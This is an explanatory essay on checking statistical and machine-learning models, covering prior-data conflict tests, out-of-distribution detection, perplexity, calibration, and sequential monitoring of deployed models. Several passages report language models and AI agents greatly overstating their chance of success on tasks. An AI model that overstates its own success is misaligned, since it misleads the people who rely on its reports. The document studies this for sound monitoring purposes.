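A Bayesian model can fail because its prior favours the wrong parameter values, or because no parameter value describes the data. Evans and Moshonov (2006), in *Checking for Prior-Data Conflict*, point out that Box's check tests for both problems at once. It can miss a bad prior or wrongly flag a good one when it is computed on the whole dataset.

Take the four measurements again. For this model, Box's p-value depends on a sum of two terms:

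(squared deviations of the readings from their average) + (average²/1.25)

If the model is right, the sum has a chi-squared distribution with four degrees of freedom. Suppose the readings are 2.5, 2.8, 3.2 and 3.5. Their average is 3, and the sum is 0.58 for their spread plus 7.2 for their average, or 7.78, which gives a p-value of 0.10. The average is surprising, but the readings are so close together that the sum hides it. Now suppose the readings are −3, −1, 1 and 3. Their average is exactly 0, as the prior predicts, but the sum is 20 + 0 and the p-value is 0.0005, so the fault is in the assumed noise.

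Evans and Moshonov's solution is to apply Box's check to a *sufficient statistic*, a summary that retains all the information in the data about the unknown parameter. In this example it is the average, because anyone who knows the average gets the same posterior with or without the individual readings. They prove that once the sufficient statistic *T* is known, the distribution of the remaining data does not depend on the prior. The remaining data therefore can't reveal anything about the prior, and including them only adds noise. The model now has three factors:

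p(data, parameters) = p(data given *T*) × p(*T*) × p(parameters given *T*)

The first factor tests the likelihood, the second tests the prior, and the third is used to draw conclusions. When *T* is the average, the first set of readings has a p-value of 0.007 and the second has a p-value of 1. *A limit result for the prior predictive*, a later paper on the same check, also shows with an example that Box's full-data probability is unsuitable for checking the prior.

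The likelihood should be tested before the prior, because a conflict with the prior means little if the likelihood is wrong. Bailey and Box (1980), in *Some Aspects of Model Estimation and Model Criticism*, recommended such an order for normal data, testing the residuals first, then the variance, then the mean. Bayarri and Berger (2000) worry that a poor prior can also bring an excellent model under suspicion. They note that analysts often want to check a model before they have thought carefully about the prior. The usual stopgap is a noninformative prior, but many of these have infinite total probability, which makes Box's check impossible to compute.

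Evans and Moshonov separate the two failures partly because the remedies differ. Enough data will overcome a bad prior, but only a new model will fix a wrong likelihood. If the average is still 3 but there are 400 measurements instead of four, the posterior is 2.99 plus or minus 0.05. The p-value is 0.003, so the conflict is just as clear, but it hardly affects the estimate.

To decide whether a conflict is harmless, Evans and Moshonov repeat the analysis with a noninformative prior and check whether the conclusions change enough to matter in practice. By their formula, 342 trials would be enough in Box's example to keep the most probable success rate within 0.05 of the observed one, whatever the outcome. Nott and colleagues think even a harmless conflict is worth knowing about, because it may expose a mistake in how the prior was formed, such as relying on an earlier experiment that was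 misreported.

A prior that rules nothing out can't conflict with any data. If every success rate is equally probable beforehand, then every number of successes in ten trials is equally probable too, and the p-value is always 1. Evans and Moshonov think a noninformative prior should guarantee this, but it is a weakness in an alarm. A foundation model trained on almost every kind of text may assign some probability to nearly anything, which would give this kind of check little power. This is inferred from the small cases and has not been measured.

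### How far did the data move the model?

Nott, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *Checking for prior-data conflict using prior to posterior divergences*, start from a different intuition. If the data change the model's conclusions far more than the model itself would predict, something is probably wrong. One of their measures of change is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average over the posterior of

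log( posterior density / prior density )

The test computes a divergence for the real data and for datasets simulated from the prior predictive distribution. The p-value is the share of simulated datasets whose divergence is at least as large as the real data's.

In the example with four measurements, the divergence is 3.28, compared with an average of 0.80 over simulated datasets. The p-value is again 0.007. The two checks give exactly the same p-value because this divergence and Evans and Moshonov's measure both depend only on how far the average of the measurements lies from the prior mean. The checks can disagree for success rates. With a uniform prior, one version of the divergence check signals a conflict when nearly all trials succeed or nearly all fail, which Nott's group admits seems strange.

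The check needs only the prior and the posterior, so the analyst does not have to identify a sufficient statistic, which may be impossible in a complicated model. The 2019 paper by Nott and colleagues adds a way to check for a particular kind of problem with the prior. The analyst embeds the prior in a larger family, such as one that allows heavier tails, and measures how quickly the probability of the data would rise as the prior moved away from its original form within that family.

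Applied software now includes these checks too. *bayprior* (Penn, 2026), a package for clinical trials, uses a Box p-value of 0.05 as its default alarm threshold. In Penn's synthetic cancer trial, the pooled opinion of two experts is that 36% of patients will respond to treatment, with a standard deviation of 11 percentage points. At the interim analysis, 18 of 40 patients (45%) have responded. The p-value is 0.50, so there is no sign of conflict. With a sceptical prior centred on 20%, the software reports a mild conflict. In its 2026 draft guidance on Bayesian methods, the US Food and Drug Administration asks companies to show that their conclusions hold under other priors, but it does not prescribe a particular diagnostic.

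The package reports five measures of conflict. Penn warns that all five are functions of the distance between the prior mean and the observed value relative to their spreads, so they are not independent evidence. In one of his examples, the "surprise index" is 0.786, the same as the standardised distance behind the p-value, although the index's stated definition gives 1.0.

The package can also build a *robust mixture prior*, which combines the original prior with a very broad one so that it adjusts automatically when the data conflict with the original. For the four measurements, suppose Normal(0, 1) has a weight of 80% and a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10 has the other 20%. If the average is 0, the posterior standard deviation is still 0.45. If the average is 3, the weight of the broad component rises to 49%, and the posterior has a mean of 2.7 and a standard deviation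 of 0.56. The posterior widens in a conflict only because the analyst included the broad component in advance.

### When unfamiliar images get the higher likelihood

Most neural networks have no explicit prior to test. Networks trained on simulated data are an exception, because their training sets are draws from a known prior predictive distribution. For other networks, researchers commonly train a generative model, which learns to produce new data like its training data, and use the likelihood it assigns to an input instead. A second network, which classifies inputs, could then skip any whose likelihood is too low. Researchers have suggested this since at least 1994.

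Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, showed that testing new data by its likelihood can fail completely. They trained a generative model called Glow on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and found that it assigned a far higher likelihood to photographs of house numbers than to its own training data. They measured likelihood in bits per dimension, the average number of bits needed to encode each colour value of each pixel, with fewer bits meaning a higher likelihood. New photographs of animals and vehicles needed 3.46 bits and house numbers only 2.39. Each image consists of 3,072 values, so the difference is about 3,300 bits per image.

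The same thing happened when they trained Glow on pictures of clothing and tested it on handwritten digits (2.96 against 1.83 bits), and when they trained it on celebrity faces and tested it on house numbers. Two other kinds of generative model failed in the same way. Stopping the training early would not have helped, because the problem was there throughout. But when they reversed the datasets, a model trained on house numbers did not give photographs of animals and vehicles a higher likelihood. Nalisnick's group could explain the difference for a simplified version of Glow by the variance of the two datasets and the curvature of the model's density. *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021) summarises the pattern as a tendency to favour data that are "simpler" than the training set.

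The result is possible because the densest point of a distribution can be very different from a typical draw. Take a standard Gaussian in 1,000 dimensions, where each coordinate is an independent Normal(0, 1) number. The density is highest at the origin. But the squared distance of a random draw from the origin is the sum of 1,000 squared coordinates, each with an average of 1. The distance is therefore close to √1000, or 31.6, and about 95% of draws lie between 30.2 and 33.0. The chance of a draw within 25 of the origin is less than one in 10²⁰. Although the density at the origin is about 10²¹⁷ times the density at a typical draw, the region near the origin has so little volume that draws almost never land there.

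Information theorists call the region where nearly all draws fall the *typical set*. A detector that rejects only low densities gives the origin its best possible score, even though the origin lies outside this set. Box's p-value also fails to flag the origin. It equals 1 there because no possible draw has a higher density.

### Testing for typicality

In response, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, proposed a test that also rejects inputs whose likelihood is too high. For a batch of *M* inputs, it computes

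distance = | average of −log p(*x*) over the batch − average of −log p(*x*) over the training data |

To set the threshold, they resample many batches of the same size from held-out data, compute the distance for each, and take a high percentile such as the 99th. They compute the second average from the training data because this gave markedly better detection in preliminary experiments, although in principle it should come from data that the model generates, as in Box's check. The test therefore compares new data with data known to be acceptable, and no longer checks whether the model describes the acceptable data well.

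The test detected the unfamiliar images in several cases where a simple likelihood threshold had failed. However, its success on the same pair of datasets varied drastically between kinds of generative model. The explanation behind the test is also in doubt, because another group, Choi and colleagues, had considered typicality as the cause of the high likelihoods and decided it was not a crucial factor.

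Because the test reduces each input to a single number, its likelihood, it passes odd inputs whose likelihood is ordinary. In the 1,000-dimensional Gaussian, the point where every coordinate equals 1 passes because it is √1000 from the origin, about the same distance as a typical random draw, though a random draw would almost never look like it. Nalisnick's group prove that with enough data the test detects any other distribution unless that distribution's typical set lies inside the model's. A model that covers more varied data has a larger typical set, so the test will miss more.

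The test is also much stronger for batches than for single inputs. Suppose new inputs come from a Gaussian whose standard deviation is 2% larger in every coordinate. This raises the average squared distance from 1,000 to about 1,040. For one input, that change is less than one standard deviation, which is very hard to detect. For the average of 25 inputs, it is 4.5 standard deviations. A factory that inspects thousands of similar parts can wait for a batch, but a robot facing one strange object has only a single input to test. Averaging can also hide a problem if some likelihoods in the batch are too high and others are too low, because they can cancel out.

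### Rare cases and cases the model does not cover

A low likelihood is ambiguous even when it is correct. *On the Detection of Conflicts in Diagnostic Bayesian Networks Using Abstraction* (Kim and Valtorta, 1995) illustrates this with a system that classifies geological samples from Earth. If someone gives it a rock from the Moon, the system computes a very low probability for the measurements. The probability could also be very low for a rare mineral that the system was designed to recognise. The user should trust the classification of the mineral, but trusting the classification of the Moon rock may be a serious mistake.

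They propose comparing the model with a deliberately crude alternative, which they call a straw model. In a system for medical diagnosis, for example, the straw model might leave out the patient's age and sex and connect each symptom directly to the diseases. A rare but covered case should be improbable under both models, and usually more so under the cruder one. If the crude model gives the evidence a higher probability, an assumption that it lacks may be at fault. The measure, due to Kathryn Laskey, is

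surprise index = log₂( probability under the straw model / probability under the original model )

If the original model is right, the index exceeds *K* with a probability of at most 2⁻ᴷ. This is because the ratio averages at most 1 under the original model, so it can exceed 20, for example, at most one time in 20. This guarantees a limit on the false-alarm rate without any reference data, provided the straw model was fixed in advance.

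Kim and Valtorta's example falls well short of that standard. They made up a network in which a positive breast examination is associated with women and diabetes with men, then entered a patient with both. This evidence had a probability of 0.0452 under the network and 0.0619 under the straw model, so the index is positive, which is enough for them to alert the user. But the ratio is only 1.37, and under Laskey's bound, a correct network could produce a higher ratio up to 73% of the time. For the bound to guarantee a false-alarm rate of at most 5%, the straw model would have to make the evidence 20 times as probable as the network does.

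Ren and colleagues (2019) later used the same idea for generative models of images, as Nalisnick and colleagues describe. They divided the likelihood of an input by its likelihood under a second model, which they trained on perturbed data so that it would capture only the background. Simple images score highly under both models, so the division can remove some of their advantage. In both versions, the detector depends on someone choosing a good alternative model. For example, it will not flag a Moon rock that is equally improbable under the geological model and the straw model.

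### Perplexity in language models

For text, the usual measure of likelihood is *perplexity*. For a text of *n* tokens it is

perplexity = exp( −(1/*n*) × sum of log p(each token given the tokens before it) )

A perplexity of 8 means that the model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among eight equally likely tokens. Bits per dimension and perplexity are the same kind of quantity on different scales, so problems with one are likely to affect the other. Nalisnick's group tested only images, but one of the models that failed, PixelCNN, generates a picture one pixel at a time, much as a language model generates text one token at a time.

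A text can have a low perplexity and still be unfamiliar, as a toy language with two words shows. Suppose the model gives "yes" a probability of 90% and "no" 10% at every position. The most probable text of 1,000 words is "yes" repeated 1,000 times, with a perplexity of 1.11. But a typical text contains about 100 instances of "no" and has a perplexity of about 1.38. The all-"yes" text has a probability of about 10⁻⁴⁶, so a user who receives it should suspect that it did not come from this language. An alarm for high perplexity would not detect it. In a text of only ten words, however, "yes" fills every position 35% of the time, and perplexity, high or low, would reveal little about a prompt that short.

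High perplexity is just as ambiguous. A list of phone numbers is unpredictable because the digits are close to random, but a language model can still copy or sort it correctly. This randomness in the data, called aleatoric uncertainty, varies so much between kinds of text that a single perplexity threshold for legal contracts, chat messages and computer code would make little sense. A designer would need either separate reference texts for each kind or a straw model, such as a much smaller language model, whose perplexity could be divided into the original model's.

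Perplexity also does not show when a fact has changed or when an ordinary question is beyond the model's ability. The question "Who is the finance minister?" has the same perplexity before and after an election, though the answer may have changed.

### When the context contradicts what a model learned

Users often give a language model documents along with a question, and a document may contradict what the model learned in training. Researchers call this a *knowledge conflict*. It resembles a prior-data conflict. The model's answer before reading the document corresponds to the prior, and the document corresponds to the data.

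For a simple question, one could compute Box's p-value directly. Suppose that, before reading any document, a language model gives four people these probabilities of being a company's chair: Ahmed 90%, Baker 6%, Chen 3% and Diaz 1%. A document then names Chen. If documents are always right, the p-value is the total probability of all reports no more probable than this one, which is 3% + 1% = 4%, or 0.04.

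But documents are sometimes wrong, and the p-value depends on how often. If 5% of them name one of the other three people at random, the p-value rises to 0.07, because a mistaken report naming Chen is then less surprising. *It's not "prior-data conflict"*, a post on a statistics blog, argues more generally that a conflict between prior and data is a conflict between two models, one of the prior information and one of how the data arise. Its example is a rise in test scores in Mississippi. Many earlier claims of big gains had not held up under careful investigation, but Mississippi's scores looked convincing. A sceptic could doubt either the lesson drawn from past cases or the account of how these scores came about.

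No published study seems to have run a formal test of this kind, with a reference distribution and a known false-alarm rate, on a large language model. Such a test would be difficult because nobody has written down the model's prior, and the probabilities it gives for an answer can change with the wording of the question. There is also no obvious sufficient statistic, since a document's tone and length, as well as its facts, may affect the answer.

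In principle, the divergence check of Nott and colleagues avoids the last problem. One could measure how much a document changes a language model's answers, then compare that with the changes produced by documents the model wrote about the same subject. This would test for prior-data conflict only if the model combined its knowledge with its context roughly as Bayes' theorem requires. For example, a model that ignored its context would never show a large change, even if the document severely contradicted its knowledge.

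*Detecting Conflicts in Evidence Synthesis Models Using Score Discrepancies* (Yang, Nott and Presanis, 2025) offers another possible template. It presents a way to find conflicts between sources of data in models of, for example, the severity of influenza. The method builds on node-splitting, which estimates the same unknown quantity once from a single source and once from everything else, then compares the estimates. For a language model, the two estimates would be its answer without the document and the answer that the document alone supports. The two must be independent, but a language model that reads the document to extract the second answer also uses its stored knowledge, so a person or a separate program might have to do the reading.

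Even a well-calibrated test would detect only that new data contradict the model's predictions. It would give the same p-value to a genuine announcement that Chen has replaced Ahmed and to a forged one with the same wording.

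## What does calibration-in-the-large show once outcomes are known?

An analyst can check calibration-in-the-large only after outcomes are known, such as whether the borrower repaid or the program ran, whereas a test for prior-data conflict can flag a problem as soon as new data arrive. The analyst compares the sum of the forecasts with the number of events that occurred. This requires no access to the model's workings, so it is as easy for a language model as for a regression.

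Suppose a model gives case *i* a probability *p*ᵢ of success, and the outcome *y*ᵢ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Analysts express the comparison in three ways:

difference = average of *y* − average of *p*

observed-to-expected ratio = sum of *y* / sum of *p*

intercept = the value of *a* that best fits logit Pr(*y*ᵢ = 1) = *a* + logit(*p*ᵢ)

Here logit(*p*) is the log odds, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)). If every forecast is 80% and 60% of the cases succeed, the difference is −0.20 and the ratio is 0.75. The intercept is logit(0.6) − logit(0.8) = 0.41 − 1.39 = −0.98.

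The ratio is most useful for rare events. A forecast of 2% and an observed rate of 1% differ by only one percentage point, but the model predicts twice as many events as occur. The intercept can also be used to correct the forecasts. Adding −0.98 to the log odds of every forecast turns 80% into 60%, 95% into 88% and 10% into 4%. Subtracting 20 percentage points instead would turn a forecast of 10% into a negative probability.

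How much a gap means depends on the number of cases. If the forecasts are right and the outcomes are independent, the standard error of the difference is

√( sum of *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ) ) / *n*

With 200 forecasts of 80%, the standard error of the observed rate is 0.028, so an observed rate of 60% is about 7 standard errors too low. With 20 forecasts the standard error is 0.089, and the same gap is only about 2 standard errors. If the model were correct, 12 or fewer successes in 20 would occur about 3% of the time.

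David Cox published the regression behind the intercept in 1958. *D. R. Cox* (Battey, 2022) lists that paper among the background to his later work. Medical statisticians adopted the regression to check models that predict disease. One of them, Ewout Steyerberg, wrote the textbook *Clinical Prediction Models* (2009) and later helped sort the meanings of "calibrated" into a hierarchy.

### Errors that cancel

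Suppose a model forecasts 90% for half its cases and 50% for the other half, but the true rate is 70% in both halves. The average forecast and the observed rate are both 70%, so the difference is 0, the ratio is 1 and the intercept is 0, even though every forecast is off by 20 points. The model's average squared error (the *Brier score*) is 0.25, the same as for a model that always forecasts 50%. Forecasting 70% every time would give a score of 0.21.

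This is why Van Calster, Nieboer and colleagues, in *A calibration hierarchy for risk models*, put calibration-in-the-large at the bottom of their hierarchy, under the name "mean calibration". The next level, weak calibration, also requires a slope of 1. To estimate the slope, the analyst fits

logit Pr(*y*ᵢ = 1) = *a* + *b* × logit(*p*ᵢ)

A slope *b* below 1 means that the forecasts are too extreme. In the example it is 0, because the outcome is unrelated to the forecast. Moderate calibration requires that the event occur in 10% of the cases with a forecast of 10%, and likewise for every other forecast. Strong calibration requires the forecast to match the event rate for every combination of the model's inputs. A model that forecasts 10% for everyone is not strongly calibrated if the true risk is 15% for men and 5% for women. Each level of calibration implies the ones below it, as *Recalibration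 Methods for Improved Clinical Utility of Risk Scores* notes, and nobody expects a model to reach strong calibration.

Analysts use "intercept" both for the value estimated with the slope fixed at 1 and for the value estimated together with the slope. Only the first measures calibration-in-the-large. *Interpretable and Calibrated Classification of Clinical Data Using Supervised Feature Binarization* estimates the intercept together with the slope and reads a positive value as a sign that the model underpredicts. In the example with cancelling errors, that fit gives an intercept of 0.85, although the average forecast is exactly right. Papers can also differ on what the sign means. *Assessing calibration and bias of a deployed machine learning malnutrition prediction model* treats a positive intercept as overestimation, the reverse of the usual convention.

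A model can have the right intercept (0) and slope (1) and still be overconfident at both ends of the scale and underconfident in the middle, according to *COX calibration analysis*, a page in the documentation for the software package calzone. A plot of observed rates against forecasts would show this, but it takes more data. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) cites a suggested minimum of 200 patients with the event and 200 without. A safeguard that needs less data is to compute calibration-in-the-large separately for groups where the errors might differ. The malnutrition study did this by race, gender, hospital and type of insurance, and corrected for the number of comparisons.

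### Moving a medical model to a new hospital

Calibration-in-the-large is usually uninformative on the data used to fit a model. Fitting a logistic regression automatically matches its average forecast to the event rate in those data, just as fitting the Poisson model in the workshop example matched the average number of faults. The check becomes informative when the model is used in a new setting.

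Van Calster and colleagues describe a model of obstructive coronary artery disease that researchers developed on 5,677 patients from 18 European and American centres, 31% of whom had the disease. Another group then tested it on 4,888 patients in Innsbruck, 44% of whom had it. The model overestimated the risk in Innsbruck, although someone who knew only those two rates would probably expect it to underestimate. The intercept was −1.04, which corrects a forecast of 50% to 26%. The slope was 0.63, so the forecasts were also too extreme. Refitting the model's coefficients to the Innsbruck data improved its calibration.

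If only the average prediction is wrong, changing the intercept may be enough. That change doesn't affect the AUROC, so a model can have a good AUROC and still be wrong on average. Two British models of cardiovascular risk had nearly identical AUROCs, 0.771 and 0.776, on two million patients. The first was well calibrated and would have selected 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, while the second overestimated the risk and would have selected 206.

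A gap at a new site therefore shows that something differs from the development data but doesn't identify what. The patients may be different, the same symptoms may carry a different risk, or the laboratory may take its measurements differently. Reporting guidelines now treat this check as a minimum. According to *Beyond discrimination*, a commentary on a psychiatric treatment score, TRIPOD+AI recommends it along with the calibration slope and a calibration plot.

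### How much do language models overestimate success?

For language models, researchers usually reverse the sign of this difference and call it *overconfidence*, which is the average confidence minus the share of correct answers. They also report the *expected calibration error*. In *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023) compute it by sorting answers into ten bins by confidence, taking the absolute gap between confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averaging the gaps weighted by the number of answers. Because gaps in opposite directions can't cancel, this error is at least as large as the overall gap. For the forecasts of 90% and 50%, it is 0.20.

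Overconfidence has been reported before. Zhu's group found that training a model to follow instructions worsened its calibration. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) found that models consistently overstated their confidence on short factual questions.

Models also overestimate other people's performance. *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud* (Borchers, Vie and Azevedo, 2026) asked GPT-4.1 for the probability that a chemistry student would get the next step of a problem right. The ten students got about 36% of the 630 steps right. When GPT-4.1 received only the student's last remark, its average forecast was 0.688, an overestimate of 0.325. When it also received the problem, the student's earlier inputs and the tutor's feedback, the average forecast rose to 0.832 and the overestimate to 0.468. The extra information improved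 the AUROC only from 0.528 to 0.572. The exact figures may not carry over to other classrooms, since the data cover ten students in one subject, but a smaller model, WizardLM-2, also overestimated the students.

The researchers also asked for a plain yes or no. With little context, GPT-4.1 then predicted success on 42% of the steps, only 5.7 percentage points too high. Calibration-in-the-large is much better here, but the gap is small because wrong "yes" and wrong "no" predictions mostly cancelled out. Only 54% of the predictions were correct, while answering "no" every time would have been correct for about 64%.

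Two studies asked models to forecast whether AI agents built on the same model would succeed. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) used 100 software tasks and asked for a forecast after the agent had written its solution. *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) used 100 tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands into a terminal, and asked for a forecast before the work began. It ran each task 32 times to measure the true success rate.

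| Model and task | Average forecast | Observed rate | Gap in points | Observed / expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex, software | 73% | 35% | 38 | 0.48 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, software | 77% | 22% | 55 | 0.29 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, software | 61% | 27% | 34 | 0.44 |
| GLM-5.2, terminal | 86% | 73% | 13 | 0.85 |
| Tmax-9B, terminal | 77% | 55% | 22 | 0.71 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, terminal | 80% | 42% | 38 | 0.53 |

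With 100 tasks, a gap of 38 points is more than eight standard errors, so chance can't explain it. GLM-5.2, a much larger model than the two below it, was the least overconfident of the three. On a harder set of 89 terminal tasks, all three lowered their forecasts, but their success rates fell by more, so the gaps grew to 15, 24 and 41 points. A model's forecast can depend little on its ability. On one of those tasks, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B both gave themselves an 88% chance of success, but GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none.

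Kaddour and colleagues also asked for forecasts while the agents were working. Claude Opus 4.5's average forecast was 37% at the halfway point and 17% at three quarters, while the actual success rate was 27%. The average must have been about right somewhere between those points, and an analyst who checked only calibration-in-the-large then would have found nothing wrong. But the AUROC was 0.52 at both points, and the model's confidence had fallen about as much on the tasks it went on to solve as on those it failed.

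Correcting the average has the same limit. Telling the reviewing model to look for bugs reduced GPT-5.2-Codex's overconfidence from 0.39 to 0.26, but lowered its forecasts equally for good and bad solutions. A standard statistical rescaling of the original forecasts cut the expected calibration error to 0.01, but the AUROC stayed at 0.58, so the forecasts were accurate on average but gave little information about any particular task.

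### Does it help to see past results?

Language models can estimate success rates accurately when they have good evidence. In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) set up panels of five simulated experts, all played by the same language model, and asked them how often a given AI agent succeeds on a cybersecurity benchmark. The panels received the other agents' scores. With GPT-5.1 or Claude Opus 4.1 as the experts, the estimates were off by 4.5 to 6.1 points on average, and the expected calibration error was between 1.6 and 4.1 points. Guessing the other agents' average score gave errors of 12 to 20 points.

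The panel's accuracy depended on the evidence it was given. When the researchers hid the names of the agents and the benchmark, the correlation between estimates and true rates fell to −0.22 on one benchmark and −0.40 on another. A panel could also be wrong when it had to extrapolate to an agent better than any it had seen. The panel's task is easier than forecasting one's own success on a single problem, because the panel estimates an overall rate and knows the rates of similar agents. The agents in the table had no such rates to work from, which may explain part of their overconfidence.

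Seeing its own track record does not always correct a model's overconfidence, though. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) offered models a series of nine coding contracts that paid a dollar for success and cost a dollar for failure. They chose contracts so that each model could complete half of them, and told it the result of each one it accepted. After eight contracts, every model still predicted an average chance of success above 50%. Some models' decisions were more sensible than their forecasts. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to accept only about half of the contracts and so made a profit, even though its forecasts fell much less than its acceptance rate. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its forecasts or its decisions, and roughly broke even.

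Developers can instead train a model on its results. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, had a small agent state its confidence *c* at every step of a task, and rewarded it with

1 − (*c* − *Y*)²

where *Y* is 1 if the whole task eventually succeeded and 0 if not. If the true probability of success is *p*, the expected reward is highest at *c* = *p*, so exaggeration doesn't pay. In a simulated household, the expected calibration error fell from 0.42 to below 0.12. The agent mostly learned which tasks it would fail. It was less able to tell a good attempt from a bad one at the same task.

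### Checking outcomes as they arrive

Users of a deployed model will want to check its outcomes repeatedly as they accumulate, but ordinary tests don't account for repeated checks. If an analyst runs a two-sided 5% test after every batch, each time on all the data so far, a correct model has about a 19% chance of raising at least one false alarm in ten equal batches, and about 25% in twenty. If the checks continue indefinitely, a false alarm is certain eventually. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) demonstrates the problem by simulation. It also shows that dividing the 5% among the checks makes a test needlessly weak, because successive tests share most of their data.

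One solution is to treat the test as a bet against the model. Take the model that always forecasts 80%, and a bettor who suspects that the true rate is 60%. She starts with 1 dollar and stakes everything on each case. A success multiplies her money by 0.6/0.8 = 0.75, and a failure multiplies it by 0.4/0.2 = 2. If the model is right, the average multiplier is

0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 2 = 1

so she can't expect to gain. A theorem by the mathematician Jean Ville then guarantees that her money has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20 dollars, no matter how long she plays or how often she looks. Reaching 20 dollars can therefore serve as an alarm with a false-alarm rate of at most 5%.

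If 12 of the first 20 cases succeed, she has 0.75¹² × 2⁸ = 8.1 dollars, and there is no alarm. An ordinary one-sided test, planned in advance for exactly 20 cases, would already have rejected the model. After 30 cases with 18 successes, she has 23 dollars and the alarm goes off. Her test takes longer because it allows her to check the results at any time. She would also lose money if the model were underconfident, so a practical test spreads its bets over several possibilities.

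Podkopaev and Ramdas apply such methods to any bounded loss, such as the error rate or the Brier score. Their test raises an alarm when

(lower bound on the average loss since deployment) > (upper bound on the average loss before deployment) + tolerance

The lower bound on the new error rate holds at all times simultaneously, even if conditions keep changing. Suppose a model made errors on 10% of 1,000 held-out cases. Hoeffding's inequality gives an upper bound of 13.9% on its original error rate, with 95% confidence. With a tolerance of 5 points, the alarm goes off once the lower bound on the new error rate exceeds 18.9%. Roboticists run similar tests on how poorly a robot performs on average.

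An average over the whole period since deployment reacts slowly when a model gets worse after a long good spell. If a model has an error rate of 10% for 1,000 cases and then 30%, its running average takes another 334 cases to pass 15%, even before allowing for chance. To remedy this, Podkopaev and Ramdas describe starting a new test at every case. This weakens the guarantee, which then only limits how often false alarms occur on average.

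*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) uses bets on ranks instead of losses. Like the rank-based alarm, it measures how far each outcome lies from the model's prediction and ranks this error among earlier errors. As long as nothing changes, the bettor can't expect to gain. The sequence of her winnings is called a *conformal test martingale*. A weighted version gives more weight to the reference cases that most resemble the new inputs, so a mild change in the inputs doesn't necessarily set off an alarm.

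After the researchers changed the relation between inputs and outcomes in three datasets, the weighted method took an average of 116, 190 and 173 cases to raise an alarm. A betting version of Podkopaev and Ramdas' test took 537, 603 and 803, with the same 1% limit on the chance of ever raising a false alarm. But the two methods test for different things, since the ranks can change without the losses getting worse. Early versions of the paper also left out a condition that the theory behind the weighted method depends on, which is that new data may depend on which values came before but not on their order. The researchers found a counterexample with three observations and added the condition, and they say this doesn't affect their experiments.

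### When outcomes are late or missing

These tests can process outcomes that arrive late and in batches, but they can't raise an alarm until the outcomes arrive. If borrowers take a year to default, a lender could make a year of bad loans before the tests detect a problem. The problem is worse if the model's own forecasts determine which outcomes anyone sees. A lender never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid. Similarly, if people review only the answers that a language model marks as doubtful, they will never see its confident mistakes, and the average for the reviewed answers is weak evidence about the rest.

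The model's own confidence cannot replace missing outcomes in this check. If a model is 73% confident on average and we therefore estimate that 73% of its answers are correct, the difference between estimated accuracy and average confidence is zero by construction, and the model passes whatever its real accuracy. GPT-5.2-Codex would have passed this way with a true success rate of 35%. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) point out in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* that monitoring methods without any true labels need assumptions about calibration that are difficult to validate.

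Asking other models is less circular, but they may make the same mistakes. Kaddour's group asked three models to forecast, before the work began, whether a task would succeed. In 87% of cases all three agreed, but only 13% of those shared forecasts were correct. Asking one model repeatedly has a similar weakness. Semantic entropy measures how much the model's answers differ in meaning, so it is low when the model makes the same mistake every time.

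A small number of true outcomes can correct the substitutes. In the simplest version of Zhang and colleagues' method, a second model labels a large number of answers as right or wrong, people check a few others, and the estimate is

error rate = (rate according to the second model) + (rate according to people − rate according to the second model, on the checked answers)

Suppose the second model marks 20% of the unchecked answers as wrong. On the checked answers, people find 30% wrong and the second model marks only 18% wrong. Adding this difference of 12 percentage points to the 20% gives an estimated error rate of 32%. The estimate is correct on average however poor the second model is, as long as the checked answers are a random sample. A better second model makes the estimate less variable, so an alarm can come sooner.

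Zhang's group tested this on a small language model that answered exam-style questions, with one human-style label for every 15 machine labels. They switched to harder questions at step 200, and the true average error passed the limit at about step 280. The alarm came at about step 500, compared with 530 when they used only the true labels. With GPT-4.1 as the second model, it came at about step 450. In an image task, they used the monitored model's own confidence as the substitute, and the alarm came at step 760 instead of 790. A purely label-free method, tried on a similar image task, raised no alarm during the experiment.

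## Can a posterior predictive check be run on a language model?

A posterior predictive check begins by drawing parameter values from the posterior and simulating data with them. A language model provides no posterior to draw from, because in-context learning leaves its weights fixed and the user sees only next-token predictions.

Jesson, Beltran-Velez and Blei (2024), in *Can Generative AI Solve Your In-Context Learning Problem?*, found a way to run the check with predictions alone. They rely on the Bayesian reading of in-context learning, which treats the examples in the prompt as data and the task as the unknown. Call a possible account of how the examples arise an explanation, *f*. The model's answer to a new query is then an average over explanations:

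p(answer given query and examples) = sum over *f* of p(answer given query and *f*) × p(*f* given examples)

In the coin example, the explanations were "fair" and "bent". For a prompt of film reviews labelled positive or negative, one explanation is that the label gives the reviewer's opinion, and another is that it depends on the review's length. Jesson and colleagues liken the prior to a library of explanations. If a model's training text contained no calculus, the library may hold nothing that fits a set of worked integrals. The model is then misspecified for that task, and its answer averages over explanations that are all wrong.

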